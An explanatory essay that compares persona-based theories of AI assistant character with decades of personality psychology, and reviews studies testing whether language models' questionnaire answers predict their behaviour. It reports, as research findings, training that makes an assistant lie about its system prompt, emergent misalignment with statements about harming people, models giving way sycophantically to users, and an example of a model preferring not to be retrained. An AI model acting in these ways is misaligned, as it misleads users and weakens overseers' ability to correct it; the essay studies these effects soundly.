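# What personality and self-concept psychology suggest about theories of AI character

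## What do persona accounts claim, and what would it mean for them to predict behaviour?

Persona accounts explain an AI assistant's behaviour by the character it plays. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a language model, a large neural network that produces text. According to persona accounts, this network has learned to speak as a helpful, knowledgeable character with traits, beliefs and aims, and the assistant declines a request because that character would decline it. When training on one topic changes how the assistant behaves on others, these accounts attribute the change to what the training examples implied about the character.

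Psychologists have long made similar claims about people. They explain acts by lasting traits, or by what people take themselves to be like. They have spent decades measuring how well such explanations predict behaviour, and have found modest success for single acts. Whether persona accounts can do better depends on what exactly they claim and on what "predict" means, since some kinds of prediction are much harder than others.

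### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they repeatedly adjust a neural network to better predict what comes next in a vast quantity of text (books, news, code, forum threads). The trained network produces a probability distribution over the next token, a word or piece of a word, given all the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and repeats.

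Predicting the next word can involve modelling characters because people wrote the text. Suppose a document argues that rutabagas are sentient. General knowledge about rutabagas is little help in predicting how it continues; a good prediction depends on what else an author who believes this would believe. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. One kind believed a certain set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each by a single author, without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one kind, the network produced propositions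 of that kind 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs about the toy world, but it had learned to model the authors who did. Andreas grants that real language models infer their authors far less cleanly, which is why they sometimes contradict themselves within a paragraph.

Such a predictor needs very little added to become something one can talk to. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes putting the model in a turn-taking program and placing a hidden passage before the user's first message. The passage describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample conversation, so the most likely continuation is whatever such an assistant would reply. If a user asks a model of this kind to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it does not settle on one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times,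 the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with the answers so far. Shanahan and colleagues think of the character similarly, as a spread of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. So even a perfect persona account would give the probabilities of different replies, and could not always predict the exact reply.

The second stage is post-training. Developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the network to make the replies they prefer more likely and the replies they dislike less likely. Most of a commercial assistant's polish comes from this stage, and persona accounts make their boldest claim about it.

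### The persona selection model

The most explicit persona account is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The paper makes two claims. First, during pre-training a language model learns to simulate many personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Second, post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and users mainly deal with this persona. From these claims it concludes that the Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished product behaves.

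The model is the network that does the computing, and the Assistant is a character in the text it generates. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs we can discuss even though he does not exist. Marks and colleagues therefore discuss what the Assistant wants or believes, but they are doubtful about using the same language for the network.

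Marks and colleagues claim no originality for any of this. The forerunners they credit include Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, Byrnes (writing in 2024), and nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*. One commenter summarised the core insight of *the void* as the idea that the assistant character started out badly underspecified, and that whatever people wrote about language models then filled in part of it. Another forerunner is Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, who treated a prompt as evidence, with the model continuing as if it were in a world where that text had appeared. They thought that further training could also act as evidence, but were unsure that this was the best description of a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. Shanahan and colleagues had considered only the model that pre-training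 produces. Marks and colleagues add the claim that post-training leaves the picture basically intact.

*The Persona Selection Model* states its account formally in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, and with it a set of hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, an input paired with a reply, is evidence for the hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that reply and against those on which it would have replied otherwise. The account therefore predicts that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that input.

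Marks and colleagues give the example of a shop that runs an assistant under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer does not see, and wants to keep those instructions private. If a customer asks what they are, the developer could train the assistant to answer that it has no system prompt, or that it is sorry but cannot disclose it. Both replies keep the instructions private, but the denial is false, and a person who gives it is someone who will lie when it suits them. By the rule, training on the denial should make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, including about matters unrelated to system prompts, so Marks and colleagues recommend the open refusal.

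Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model initially assigns 90% probability to the Assistant being honest and 10% to it lying when convenient. An honest character would issue the false denial once in 100 such conversations, and a convenient liar 50 times. After one denial, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for honesty and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for lying, so the liar's probability rises from 10% to about 85%. If the honest character would refuse openly 60 times in 100 and the liar 30 times, one open refusal instead lowers the liar's probability from 10% to about 5%. Actual training proceeds by many small adjustments, and Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to equate it with this kind of updating. More importantly, nobody knows the real numbers, and the theory provides no procedure for finding them.

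Marks and colleagues hope for theories that let people predict how AI systems will behave in new situations and how different training will change them. An account could succeed at one kind of prediction and fail at the other. As an example of the first, they say one can predict from Claude's preference against answering harmful requests that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. The system-prompt case is an example of the second.

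### Three fields of psychology that resemble it

Trait psychology describes people by lasting tendencies, such as conscientiousness. Psychologists usually measure these tendencies by questionnaire and then compare the results with what people do. Trait psychology resembles the part of a persona account that describes what the Assistant is like and predicts its behaviour from that description.

Self-perception theory holds that people often learn what they are like as an onlooker would, from their own acts and the circumstances. For example, someone who notices that she gave to charity without pressure may conclude that she is generous. The training rule and inoculation prompting have the same structure. In inoculation prompting, developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples so that the behaviour implies less about character.

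According to identity-based motivation theory, a self-concept influences behaviour because people lean towards acts that seem right for someone like them, and the situation affects which identity is on their mind. This resembles the last step of a persona account, in which what the Assistant takes itself to be influences what it does next.

The analogy with self-perception is imperfect. A woman who concludes that she is generous makes an inference about herself, whereas in the persona selection model the network makes an inference about a character. Training also changes the network directly, whether or not anything that should be called inference takes place.

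### Three numbers

Research on people reports its successes in a few standard statistics, and much of the research on language models has adopted them.

A correlation, r, measures how closely two quantities vary together. It ranges from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Suppose conscientiousness correlates with punctuality at r = 0.3. If both follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people in the more conscientious half will also be in the more punctual half, compared with 50 if the two traits were unrelated.

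The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. When r is 0.3, that share is 0.09, so the trait leaves 91% of the variation in punctuality unexplained.

The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) within the groups. If people who read an appeal give £12 on average, people who don't read it give £10, and gifts within each group have a standard deviation of £4, then d = 0.5. Some researchers report g, which is d with a small correction for small samples.

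None of these is a prediction by itself. Forecasts can also be badly wrong even when r is high. If a theory predicts lying rates of 10, 20 and 30% for three models whose true rates are 1, 2 and 3%, the correlation between the predicted and true rates is 1.

### Four grades of prediction

A theory might get any of four things right: the direction of an effect, the ranking of cases, the size of an effect, and the conditions under which the prediction fails.

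The training rule most naturally predicts the direction in which behaviour will change. For example, training a model on false denials should make it more dishonest. This is a real prediction, since its dishonesty could have stayed the same. But someone has to decide what a reply implies about character, and replies are often ambiguous. In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, some models trained on insecure code produced statements about wanting to harm people. Marks and colleagues list malicious, subversive and sarcastic characters as ones that would write such code. A malicious assistant and a sarcastic one should behave quite differently when given a real task, so the rule predicts a direction only for behaviour on which the candidate characters agree.

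To rank cases, the account would have to predict which of several training sets will produce the most dishonesty, or which of several models will lie most often. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking people beforehand how much each training set reveals about the character of whoever wrote the replies. They would then train a copy of the model on each set and correlate the judgments with how dishonest each copy is.

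Size is harder, and the best example of it comes from outside the persona selection model. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, took five language models and trained them further on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine. They then measured how often the models gave answers of the same kind there and on other subjects, such as do-it-yourself repairs. Across many training settings the two rates fell close to a straight line, once the researchers had converted each rate with the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, Φ:

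$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other subject}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained subject}})$$

Here α sets the height of the line and β its slope. With made-up values of α = -0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of repair questions, and one at 84% on medicine would reach about 54% on repairs. In the actual data for medicine and repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation (R squared was 0.97). In a tougher test, which fitted the line on four of the models and forecast the fifth, the median R squared was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

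These figures are much higher than r = 0.3 could produce, but the prediction task was easier, because each point on the line is a rate over many replies, whereas the modest results in psychology concern single acts. The forecasts also did not come from reasoning about character. Mukherjee and colleagues use "persona" for any consistent pattern of behaviour that can be described briefly, and they had to measure α and β before they could forecast anything. The training rule, as it stands, does not easily account for one of their findings, because it has no term for where in the network the learning happens. When they confined the changes to three layers near the network's input, unsafe medical advice spread to repairs with a slope of 0.63; with three layers near the output, the slope was 0.37. The examples were the same in both cases, so whatever they implied about the Assistant was the same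 too.

The persona selection model is weakest in specifying what would count as a failure. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the Assistant need not be one consistent persona, that the model may drop out of character or play it badly, and that whether personas account for all of an assistant's behaviour is an open question. Each qualification is sensible, but together they can explain away many failed predictions. When a model capable of advanced mathematics wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9, for example, they attribute the error to the limits of the underlying network and do not revise their account of the character. They may well be right, but they make that attribution after the fact, and such an error could count against the theory only under a criterion fixed in advance.

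The line that Mukherjee and colleagues fitted also has exceptions. When the training subject was extreme sports and the test subject was medicine, one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, had a slope of 0.16, against 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four. The choice of layers, which mattered so much for unsafe advice, made almost no difference for sycophancy. The researchers found these exceptions in their results and had no theory that predicted them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) addresses the closely related question of why some trained behaviours spread to other contexts and others don't. It proposes that how far a behaviour spreads depends on how the persona evoked by the training context relates to the model's default persona.

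## How well do personality traits predict what people do?

Personality psychologists argued for more than two decades about how far a person's behaviour in one setting carries over to another. They now agree on most of the numbers, but agree less about whether those numbers mean that traits predict behaviour well. Scores on a trait questionnaire correlate at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 with a single act, and at around 0.5 with a person's average behaviour over days or weeks.

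### Mischel's challenge

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, a review of the evidence on personality tests. In its best-known passage, which Funder (2009) quotes in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Mischel observed that trait scores from questionnaires repeatedly showed correlations between 0.20 and 0.30 with almost any measure that was not another questionnaire. He suggested calling this the "personality coefficient". He acknowledged that correlations between two questionnaires were often much higher, but those are less impressive because someone who ticks "I am outgoing" on one form will probably tick "I enjoy parties" on the next, whether or not she goes to parties.

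Mischel also reviewed studies that compared what the same people did in two different situations, including Hartshorne and May's 1928 work on children's moral character. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) reports that these correlations were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. Later writers often merge them with the correlations between tests and acts into a single ceiling of 0.30, which Richard Nisbett raised to 0.40 in 1980. The low correlations between acts were the bigger problem for the idea of stable traits. Weak prediction from tests may only mean that the tests are poor, but if acts predict each other badly, there is little consistency for any test to find.

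Mischel concluded that behaviour is too inconsistent for broad traits such as honesty to describe people accurately. Others, called situationists, went further. They held that the situation matters more than the person, and that explaining people's behaviour by their character is a basic mistake, the "fundamental attribution error".

Correlations between traits and behaviour don't show how much situations explain, which has to be measured directly. If a trait leaves 91% of the variation in some behaviour unexplained, that 91% can reflect other traits, measurement error and chance as well as the situation.

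### Is 0.30 small?

Defenders of traits answered first that 0.30 is more useful than it sounds. They relied on a display that Rosenthal and Rubin published in 1982. Suppose half of a group scores high on a trait and half low, and half of the group goes on to do some act. If the correlation between these two yes-or-no facts is r, then predicting the act for the high scorers and its absence for the low scorers is correct this often:

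$$\text{share correct} = 0.5 + \frac{r}{2}$$

That gives 65% accuracy for a correlation of 0.30 and 70% for 0.40, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of Funder's own textbook (W. W. Norton), points out that an employer choosing people for an expensive training programme would welcome 70% accuracy.

These percentages slightly overstate how well traits predict behaviour. They are calculated as if the correlation were between two yes-or-no facts, but most trait scores and many behaviours vary by degree. The figures drop to about 60% and 63% for two bell curves split at the middle, as in the earlier example of punctuality. The percentage means very little for rare acts. If 2% of employees steal, predicting that nobody will steal is right 98% of the time, and no questionnaire with a correlation of 0.30 will do better than that.

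The second answer was that situations predict behavior no better than traits do. In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer took some of the most famous experiments in social psychology, which situationists liked to cite, and converted their results into correlations. Helping a stranger in distress correlated at -0.39 with being in a hurry and at -0.38 with the number of bystanders. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks, obedience correlated at 0.42 with the isolation of the victim and at 0.36 with the closeness of the authority figure. Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota later reviewed social psychology much more widely and found that a typical situational effect corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

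This comparison refutes the argument that correlations of 0.30 or 0.40 are too small for traits to be real, since by that standard most of the classic situational effects would not be real either. It can't settle whether persons or situations matter more, because an experimenter can increase the effect of a situation by making it more extreme, for example with a larger bribe or a louder alarm.

When an act has many causes, we should also expect each one to have a low correlation with it. If k independent causes contribute equally to an act, and nothing else does, each correlates with it at 1/√k, which is 0.50 for four causes and 0.32 for ten. Funder cites Ahadi and Diener for the point that correlations like Mischel's may be about as high as theory allows when behaviour has many determinants. I find this persuasive as a defence of traits as causes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to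 predict the act, because they would still have to measure the other causes.

Situationists often argued from experiments in which a small change of circumstances had a large effect on everyone. In one, children waited twice as long for a treat after a slight change in what was in front of them. In an earlier review, *Personality* (2001), Funder replied that a shift in the average doesn't determine whether people keep the same rank order. If every child waits twice as long, the most patient child in the first condition is still the most patient in the second, and the correlation between the two conditions is 1.

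The two sides differ in how they describe the extent to which people keep their rank order across situations, even though they cite nearly the same figures. Funder claims in his textbook that the most talkative person at a party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue at a government office. Fleeson writes that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. If the correlation between two settings is 0.40 and talkativeness follows a bell curve, the most talkative of twenty guests at a party would rank, on average, around sixth in the other setting. She is more likely than any other individual guest to rank first there, but it is much more likely that one of the other nineteen will.

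### From one act to many

Seymour Epstein's 1979 reply changed what people were trying to predict, from single acts to a person's average behavior. Any one act depends on the trait and on many other things, such as a bad night's sleep or who else is in the room. Over many acts these other influences tend to cancel out, so a trait should predict a person's average much better than it predicts any single act.

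The size of the gain follows from two quantities. Let v be the correlation between the trait score and one act, and c the average correlation between one act and another. Put every measure on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and add up n acts. The covariance of the trait score with this sum is nv, because each act contributes v. The variance of the sum is n + n(n − 1)c, because each act contributes 1 and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes c. The correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of the sum:

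$$v_n = \frac{nv}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}} = \frac{v\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}$$

Dividing the sum by n to get an average leaves the correlation unchanged.

Suppose v is 0.20, the bottom of Mischel's range, and c is 0.15. The correlation is then 0.20 for one act, about 0.41 for the average of ten acts, and 0.47 for the average of twenty-five. As n grows, it approaches v/√c, about 0.52 here. More observations can't raise it past that limit, because by then the average contains almost no noise and the mismatch between the questionnaire and the person's long-run behaviour keeps the correlation below 1.

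Past behaviour can predict what people do better than the questionnaire can. Under the same assumptions, if two single acts correlate at c, the average of n acts correlates with the average of n other acts at nc/(1 + (n − 1)c). When c is 0.15, that is 0.64 for ten acts and 0.90 for fifty, so averages of many acts can predict one another very well even when single acts barely do.

Averaging behavior over many occasions doesn't make any single act easier to predict. Funder thinks this is usually acceptable, since someone choosing a flatmate or an employee wants to know how the person will generally behave. It is less acceptable when one occasion matters a great deal, as when a guard is offered a bribe once in his career, because the relevant correlation is then still 0.20.

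The gain also depends on where researchers observe the acts. If they watch people in only one setting, the acts resemble each other partly because the setting is the same, so c rises but v does not. If c rises to 0.40, the limit falls from 0.52 to 0.32. People also live in different settings. A librarian may be quiet week after week because libraries are quiet, in which case her steady average reflects her character less than it seems to.

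### Behaviour over days and weeks

William Fleeson tested both sides of the dispute in the same people. For a few weeks, his participants carried electronic organisers and rated several times a day, from 1 to 7, how well each of five traits described what they were doing at the time. The traits were the "Big Five" that most personality researchers now use: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and intellect (often called openness to experience).

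The typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages varied from each other. Someone whom friends would call an extravert spent a good part of the week behaving like an introvert. But people's average ratings for one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages for another week. Fleeson concluded that both sides had been right, because traits predict little about what someone is doing at a given moment but describe very well how that person acts over longer periods.

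The 0.9 figure compares behaviour with behaviour. Predicting behaviour from a questionnaire is harder. *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation* (Fleeson and Gallagher, 2009) combined 15 studies of this kind, with more than 20,000 reports of behaviour. People's scores on ordinary trait questionnaires correlated with their average behaviour at between 0.42 and 0.56, depending on the trait. These correlations are close to the limit of 0.52 in the invented example and roughly double Mischel's coefficient.

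*How Stable, Really?* (2022), a later paper on fluctuations in personality, adds that trait scores in these studies also predicted behaviour at randomly chosen moments well, though "well" must be relative. By the aggregation formula, the correlation for a single moment is the long-run correlation times √c. If c is between 0.15 and 0.40, the correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 for averages imply roughly 0.16 to 0.35 for a single moment, which is about what Mischel reported.

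The measure of behaviour also has a weakness, because participants described their own conduct. A person who thinks of herself as organised could rate herself as organised both on the questionnaire and during the day, even if she did not act that way. Asking people about their behaviour in the moment is better than asking them to remember a month, but it does not provide the independent evidence that Mischel had asked for. Funder complains that many studies of the "behavioral correlates" of personality actually compare one questionnaire with another.

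### Divorce, work and death

Researchers can establish whether a person has died without relying on self-ratings. In *The Power of Personality*, Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues (2007) collected studies that had measured people's traits and then followed them, sometimes for decades, to see who died, who divorced and who did well at work. For comparison, they collected similar studies of socioeconomic status and IQ, which most people accept as important influences on a life. The table gives the average size of each association, ignoring its sign.

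| Outcome | Socioeconomic status | IQ | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (correlation) | 0.02 | 0.06 | Conscientiousness 0.09; extraversion or positive emotion 0.07; neuroticism 0.05; hostility 0.04 |
| Divorce (correlation) | 0.05 | Too few studies | Agreeableness 0.18; neuroticism 0.17; conscientiousness 0.13 |
| Success at work (standardised regression weight) | 0.09; parental income 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

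The effects are mostly in the directions one would guess. Conscientious people lived longer and divorced less, and neurotic people divorced more. By this standard, traits predict at least as well as socioeconomic status does. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because many of the studies of status used huge or nationally representative samples, while the trait studies mostly used whoever was available. The figure for conscientiousness and death is based on four studies.

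All these correlations are small, and most are smaller than the personality coefficient that started the debate. Roberts and colleagues reply that small correlations can matter a lot across a population. Taking aspirin correlates with avoiding a heart attack at only about 0.03, yet in one large study this corresponded to 85 fewer heart attacks. A health service therefore has good reason to care about conscientiousness, but a particular couple can learn almost nothing from these correlations about whether they will divorce.

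In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019), Christopher Soto checked whether such findings hold up by repeating 78 published tests of a link between a Big Five trait and a life outcome, with a median sample of 1,504 people. He found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in 87% of them, and the effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. This is a strong record on direction for a field whose critics had for years questioned whether traits exist, though the earlier studies somewhat overstated the size of the effects.

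### If-then signatures

In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that what is stable about a person is a pattern of responses to particular kinds of situation. Two children might shout and hit equally often over a summer, one when other children tease him and the other when an adult tells him off. They would get the same trait score for aggression, but they have different if-then signatures, which also predict when each child will be aggressive. Aggregating behavior across situations averages out these patterns as noise, and Mischel and Shoda thought this discarded much of what personality is.

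Signatures, the patterns in how a person's behaviour changes across situations, are hard to measure. Funder reports that Fournier, Moskowitz and Zuroff (2008) found a stability of around 0.80 for people's general levels of behaviour, but only about 0.30 for the same people's signatures. That is close to the upper limit Mischel (1968) put on correlations between traits and behaviour.

Some of that gap is statistical. A signature is what remains after one subtracts a person's general level, and subtraction removes the part that researchers measure best while keeping all the error. Suppose they measure a child's aggression towards peers and towards adults, each with a reliability of 0.80 (the correlation that they would get on repeating the measurement), and suppose the two correlate at 0.70. If both have the same spread, the reliability of the difference between them is

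$$\frac{0.80 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} \approx 0.33$$

So a stability of 0.30 is compatible with real and lasting signatures that the researchers observed too few times. It is also a fair measure of how useful a signature is to anyone with that much data.

Narrowing the trait leads to a related problem. Funder gives the example of Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home, except that at home she does decide how to spend the money. Each qualification makes the description more accurate but also brings it closer to a list of what Mary has already done. We explain nothing by concluding from her dominance in business meetings that she tends to be dominant in business meetings. It is riskier, and therefore more informative, to infer from someone's many friends that he is an extravert, and from this that he likes loud music. Funder suggests that the eventual test of a theory of personality will be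 whether it predicts behaviour in new and unique situations. Broad traits at least give us a prediction there, but we can't use a signature to predict behaviour in situations unlike those in which someone has observed the person, unless a theory explains which situations are alike.

### Asking about the act itself

Matching the measure to the act also improves prediction. For example, asking people whether they intend to go running on Tuesday evening is a much better way to find out who will go than asking whether they are health-conscious.

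Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour builds on this. In his account, the immediate cause of a deliberate act is the intention to do it. The intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, whether she thinks people who matter to her would approve, and how much control she believes she has over it. This last belief can also predict the act directly, since people sometimes intend things they can't carry out. Ajzen requires researchers to measure all of these for the same action, target, context and time as the behaviour.

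*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) reviewed 185 studies and found an average correlation of 0.47 between intention and behaviour. This is well above 0.30 and involves no averaging over many different acts. It still leaves about 78% of the variation in behaviour unexplained, even though the researchers had in effect asked people what they were about to do. The theory as a whole explained 31% of the variation when people reported their own behaviour, and 21% when researchers observed it or had an objective record of it.

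An intention also predicts a much narrower range of behavior than a trait does. Someone has to ask about each act beforehand, and people have to be willing to admit what they intend. A measure of conscientiousness predicts any single act less accurately, but it applies to a very large number of acts at once. Researchers have since given both kinds of measure to language models, where they face the same tradeoff between breadth and accuracy.

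### Strong and weak situations

Traits also predict behaviour better in some situations than in others. Nearly all drivers, cautious or reckless, stop at a red light, so there is little difference in behaviour for a trait to predict. On an empty motorway, the reckless ones speed. Psychologists call a situation strong when its rules and cues make clear what everyone should do, and weak when it leaves people to decide for themselves.

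*The Person–Situation Debate Revisited* (Judge and Zapata, 2015) tested the idea on job performance. Earlier results had been mixed, partly because researchers had measured situation strength in many ways. Judge and Zapata gathered published correlations between the Big Five and performance, and coded the occupations by features of the work. All five traits predicted performance better in jobs where the work was unstructured and employees had discretion over how to do it.

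They also tested a more specific idea, trait activation, which holds that situations bring out particular traits by giving people a chance to show them. Extraversion predicted performance better in jobs that require social skills, and openness predicted it better in jobs that require innovation. Agreeableness was less of an advantage in competitive work.

Since people weren't randomly assigned to their occupations, something else about unstructured jobs might explain part of the difference. Even so, the finding suggests that the personality coefficient varies. A correlation of 0.30 averages over situations where character can affect behavior a lot and situations where it hardly can, and a good measure of the situation would let psychologists predict which are which. They have been slow to develop such measures. Judge and Zapata quote Funder's 2008 complaint that the situational variables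 in published research are "almost completely ad hoc".

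## Do the measured traits of language models predict what they do?

Researchers can give a language model the questionnaires that psychologists give people, then set it tasks to test whether it behaves as its answers describe. A group based at Caltech has published two studies of this kind. In the first, a model's answers to a Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing about its behaviour. In the second, answers to questions about specific acts predicted behaviour much better, but they predicted one important behaviour only while they were still in the model's context.

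### Steady answers, unrelated behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models fresh from pre-training with their post-trained versions, using a Big Five questionnaire and another about self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. Because models draw their replies at random, each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the draws are). The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the others did, and their Big Five answers varied about 40% less. Their traits were also correlated much as they are in people, with self-regulation rising with conscientiousness and falling with neuroticism. These questionnaire results alone might suggest that post-training had given the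 models a personality.

To test whether that personality showed in behaviour, Han and colleagues adapted classic psychological tasks for 12 post-trained models, including larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a card game, each model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In a written version of the Implicit Association Test, it matched names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", which gave a score for stereotyping. It also answered factual questions, some about things that don't exist, and rated its confidence twice. The two measures of honesty were the gap between confidence and accuracy and the consistency of the two ratings. Finally, it judged moral dilemmas, then saw each again with a user's contrary opinion. Changing its answer counted as sycophancy.

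For each trait and task, the researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of the relation. About 24% of the associations in the models were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The 24% figure is less damaging than it looks, because significance depends on sample size. With 27 independent observations, a true correlation of 0.20, which is typical between traits and single acts in people, would reach significance only about one time in six but would have the right sign about five times in six. Agreement in sign is therefore the fairer test, and most of the models failed it. Across traits, agreement ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and none was clearly different from chance.

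The largest models did somewhat better. Signs agreed with the human pattern 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen-235B, though only Qwen-235B was clearly above chance. But later evidence doesn't suggest that the problem will disappear as models grow. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between how 14 models described themselves and how they behaved, using the mean squared difference across the Big Five. Among the larger Qwen3 models, the gap grew with size, from 0.23 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 1.54 for the 235-billion-parameter one. The gap for people was 0.45. The smallest Qwen3 model had a gap of 0.19, but only because all its scores were near the middle of the scale.

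These two results can both be true, because a model that exaggerates all its virtues by the same amount would have a large gap between its self-description and its behaviour even if they were correlated. Yang and colleagues also note that the Qwen3 models may differ in their training as well as their size.

Yang and colleagues' study is also useful because they tried their tasks on people first. They kept only the 11 tasks on which people's behaviour correlated (0.21 to 0.54) with the matching part of a personality questionnaire. Those figures are probably a little high, since the researchers revised or replaced tasks until they worked. This testing answers an objection to the first study, that its tasks might not reflect the intended traits even in people. When Yang and colleagues assigned personas to the models, most models still reflected the personas more consistently in self-reports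 than in decisions.

Han and colleagues had found an even starker gap between models' self-reports and their behavior. They added a prompt telling the model to be agreeable, then tested how well its scores predicted whether the prompt was present. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 50 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95). An equal rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03), which is indistinguishable from no relation. Across three versions of the prompt, sycophancy at best weakly predicted its presence. A prompt for self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game.

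The prompt greatly changed what the models reported about themselves but hardly changed what they did. Whether a model gives way on a moral dilemma is a debatable test of agreeableness, since plenty of warm people have firm views, but that explains only part of such a large difference.

### Was it the models or the questionnaire?

Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, so the first study may have used a poor instrument. Its successor, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), compared the Big Five with questions about specific acts. These questions were based on the theory of planned behaviour, which had reached a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour in people.

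The study covered 11 models and four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. For each task the researchers wrote questions about two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. The model answered questions about one of the policies, including its attitude to the policy and its intention to follow it, and then did the task. The researchers did not instruct it to be consistent. With two policies and 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, each model produced about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour. The researchers correlated self-report with behaviour within each model and averaged the results.

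They also ran everything twice, once with the questions and the task in the same conversation, and once with the task in a new conversation that had the same settings but no record of the model's answers. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two versions.

| Task | Self-report used | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
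|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | -0.07 | -0.02 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | -0.59 | -0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40 when implicit bias is left out. Under the same conditions, the Big Five failed to predict behavior on the same three tasks, with a best correlation of about 0.07. Only 3 of 88 trait-task correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and 2 of those 3 had the wrong sign. When the models had personas to play, their Big Five answers were about as internally consistent as people's, so random answering doesn't explain the failure.

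So the choice of instrument matters a great deal. But the models also don't behave as one would expect of a person with settled intentions, most clearly in sycophancy. Their answers about deferring to others were fairly similar whether or not the task followed (the correlation was 0.59), but their behaviour depended on whether they had just answered the questions. Several models almost never gave way to the user after answering questions about independent judgment, but gave way 75 to 100% of the time in a new conversation. The reversal was almost complete in Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1.

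Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why self-report and behaviour might agree. One is a common cause, where training shaped both what the model says about itself and what it does, so the two match even when the model can't see its earlier answers. The other is priming, where the questions and answers are still in the conversation and influence what the model does next. Testing behaviour in a separate conversation removes priming but not a common cause. By this test, the agreement on sycophancy came from priming.

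We should expect roughly this kind of priming from a text predictor. If a speaker in a transcript says they are independent-minded, the most likely continuation is one where they act that way. The result fits the older idea that a model begins with a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that these models have a fixed degree of sycophancy that a questionnaire could detect.

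Implicit bias still correlated with self-report across conversations, but inversely. The more firmly a model reported an intention to avoid bias, the less its behaviour fitted that intention. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a prejudice backfire, and suggest that safety training has changed models' statements about bias more than their associations.

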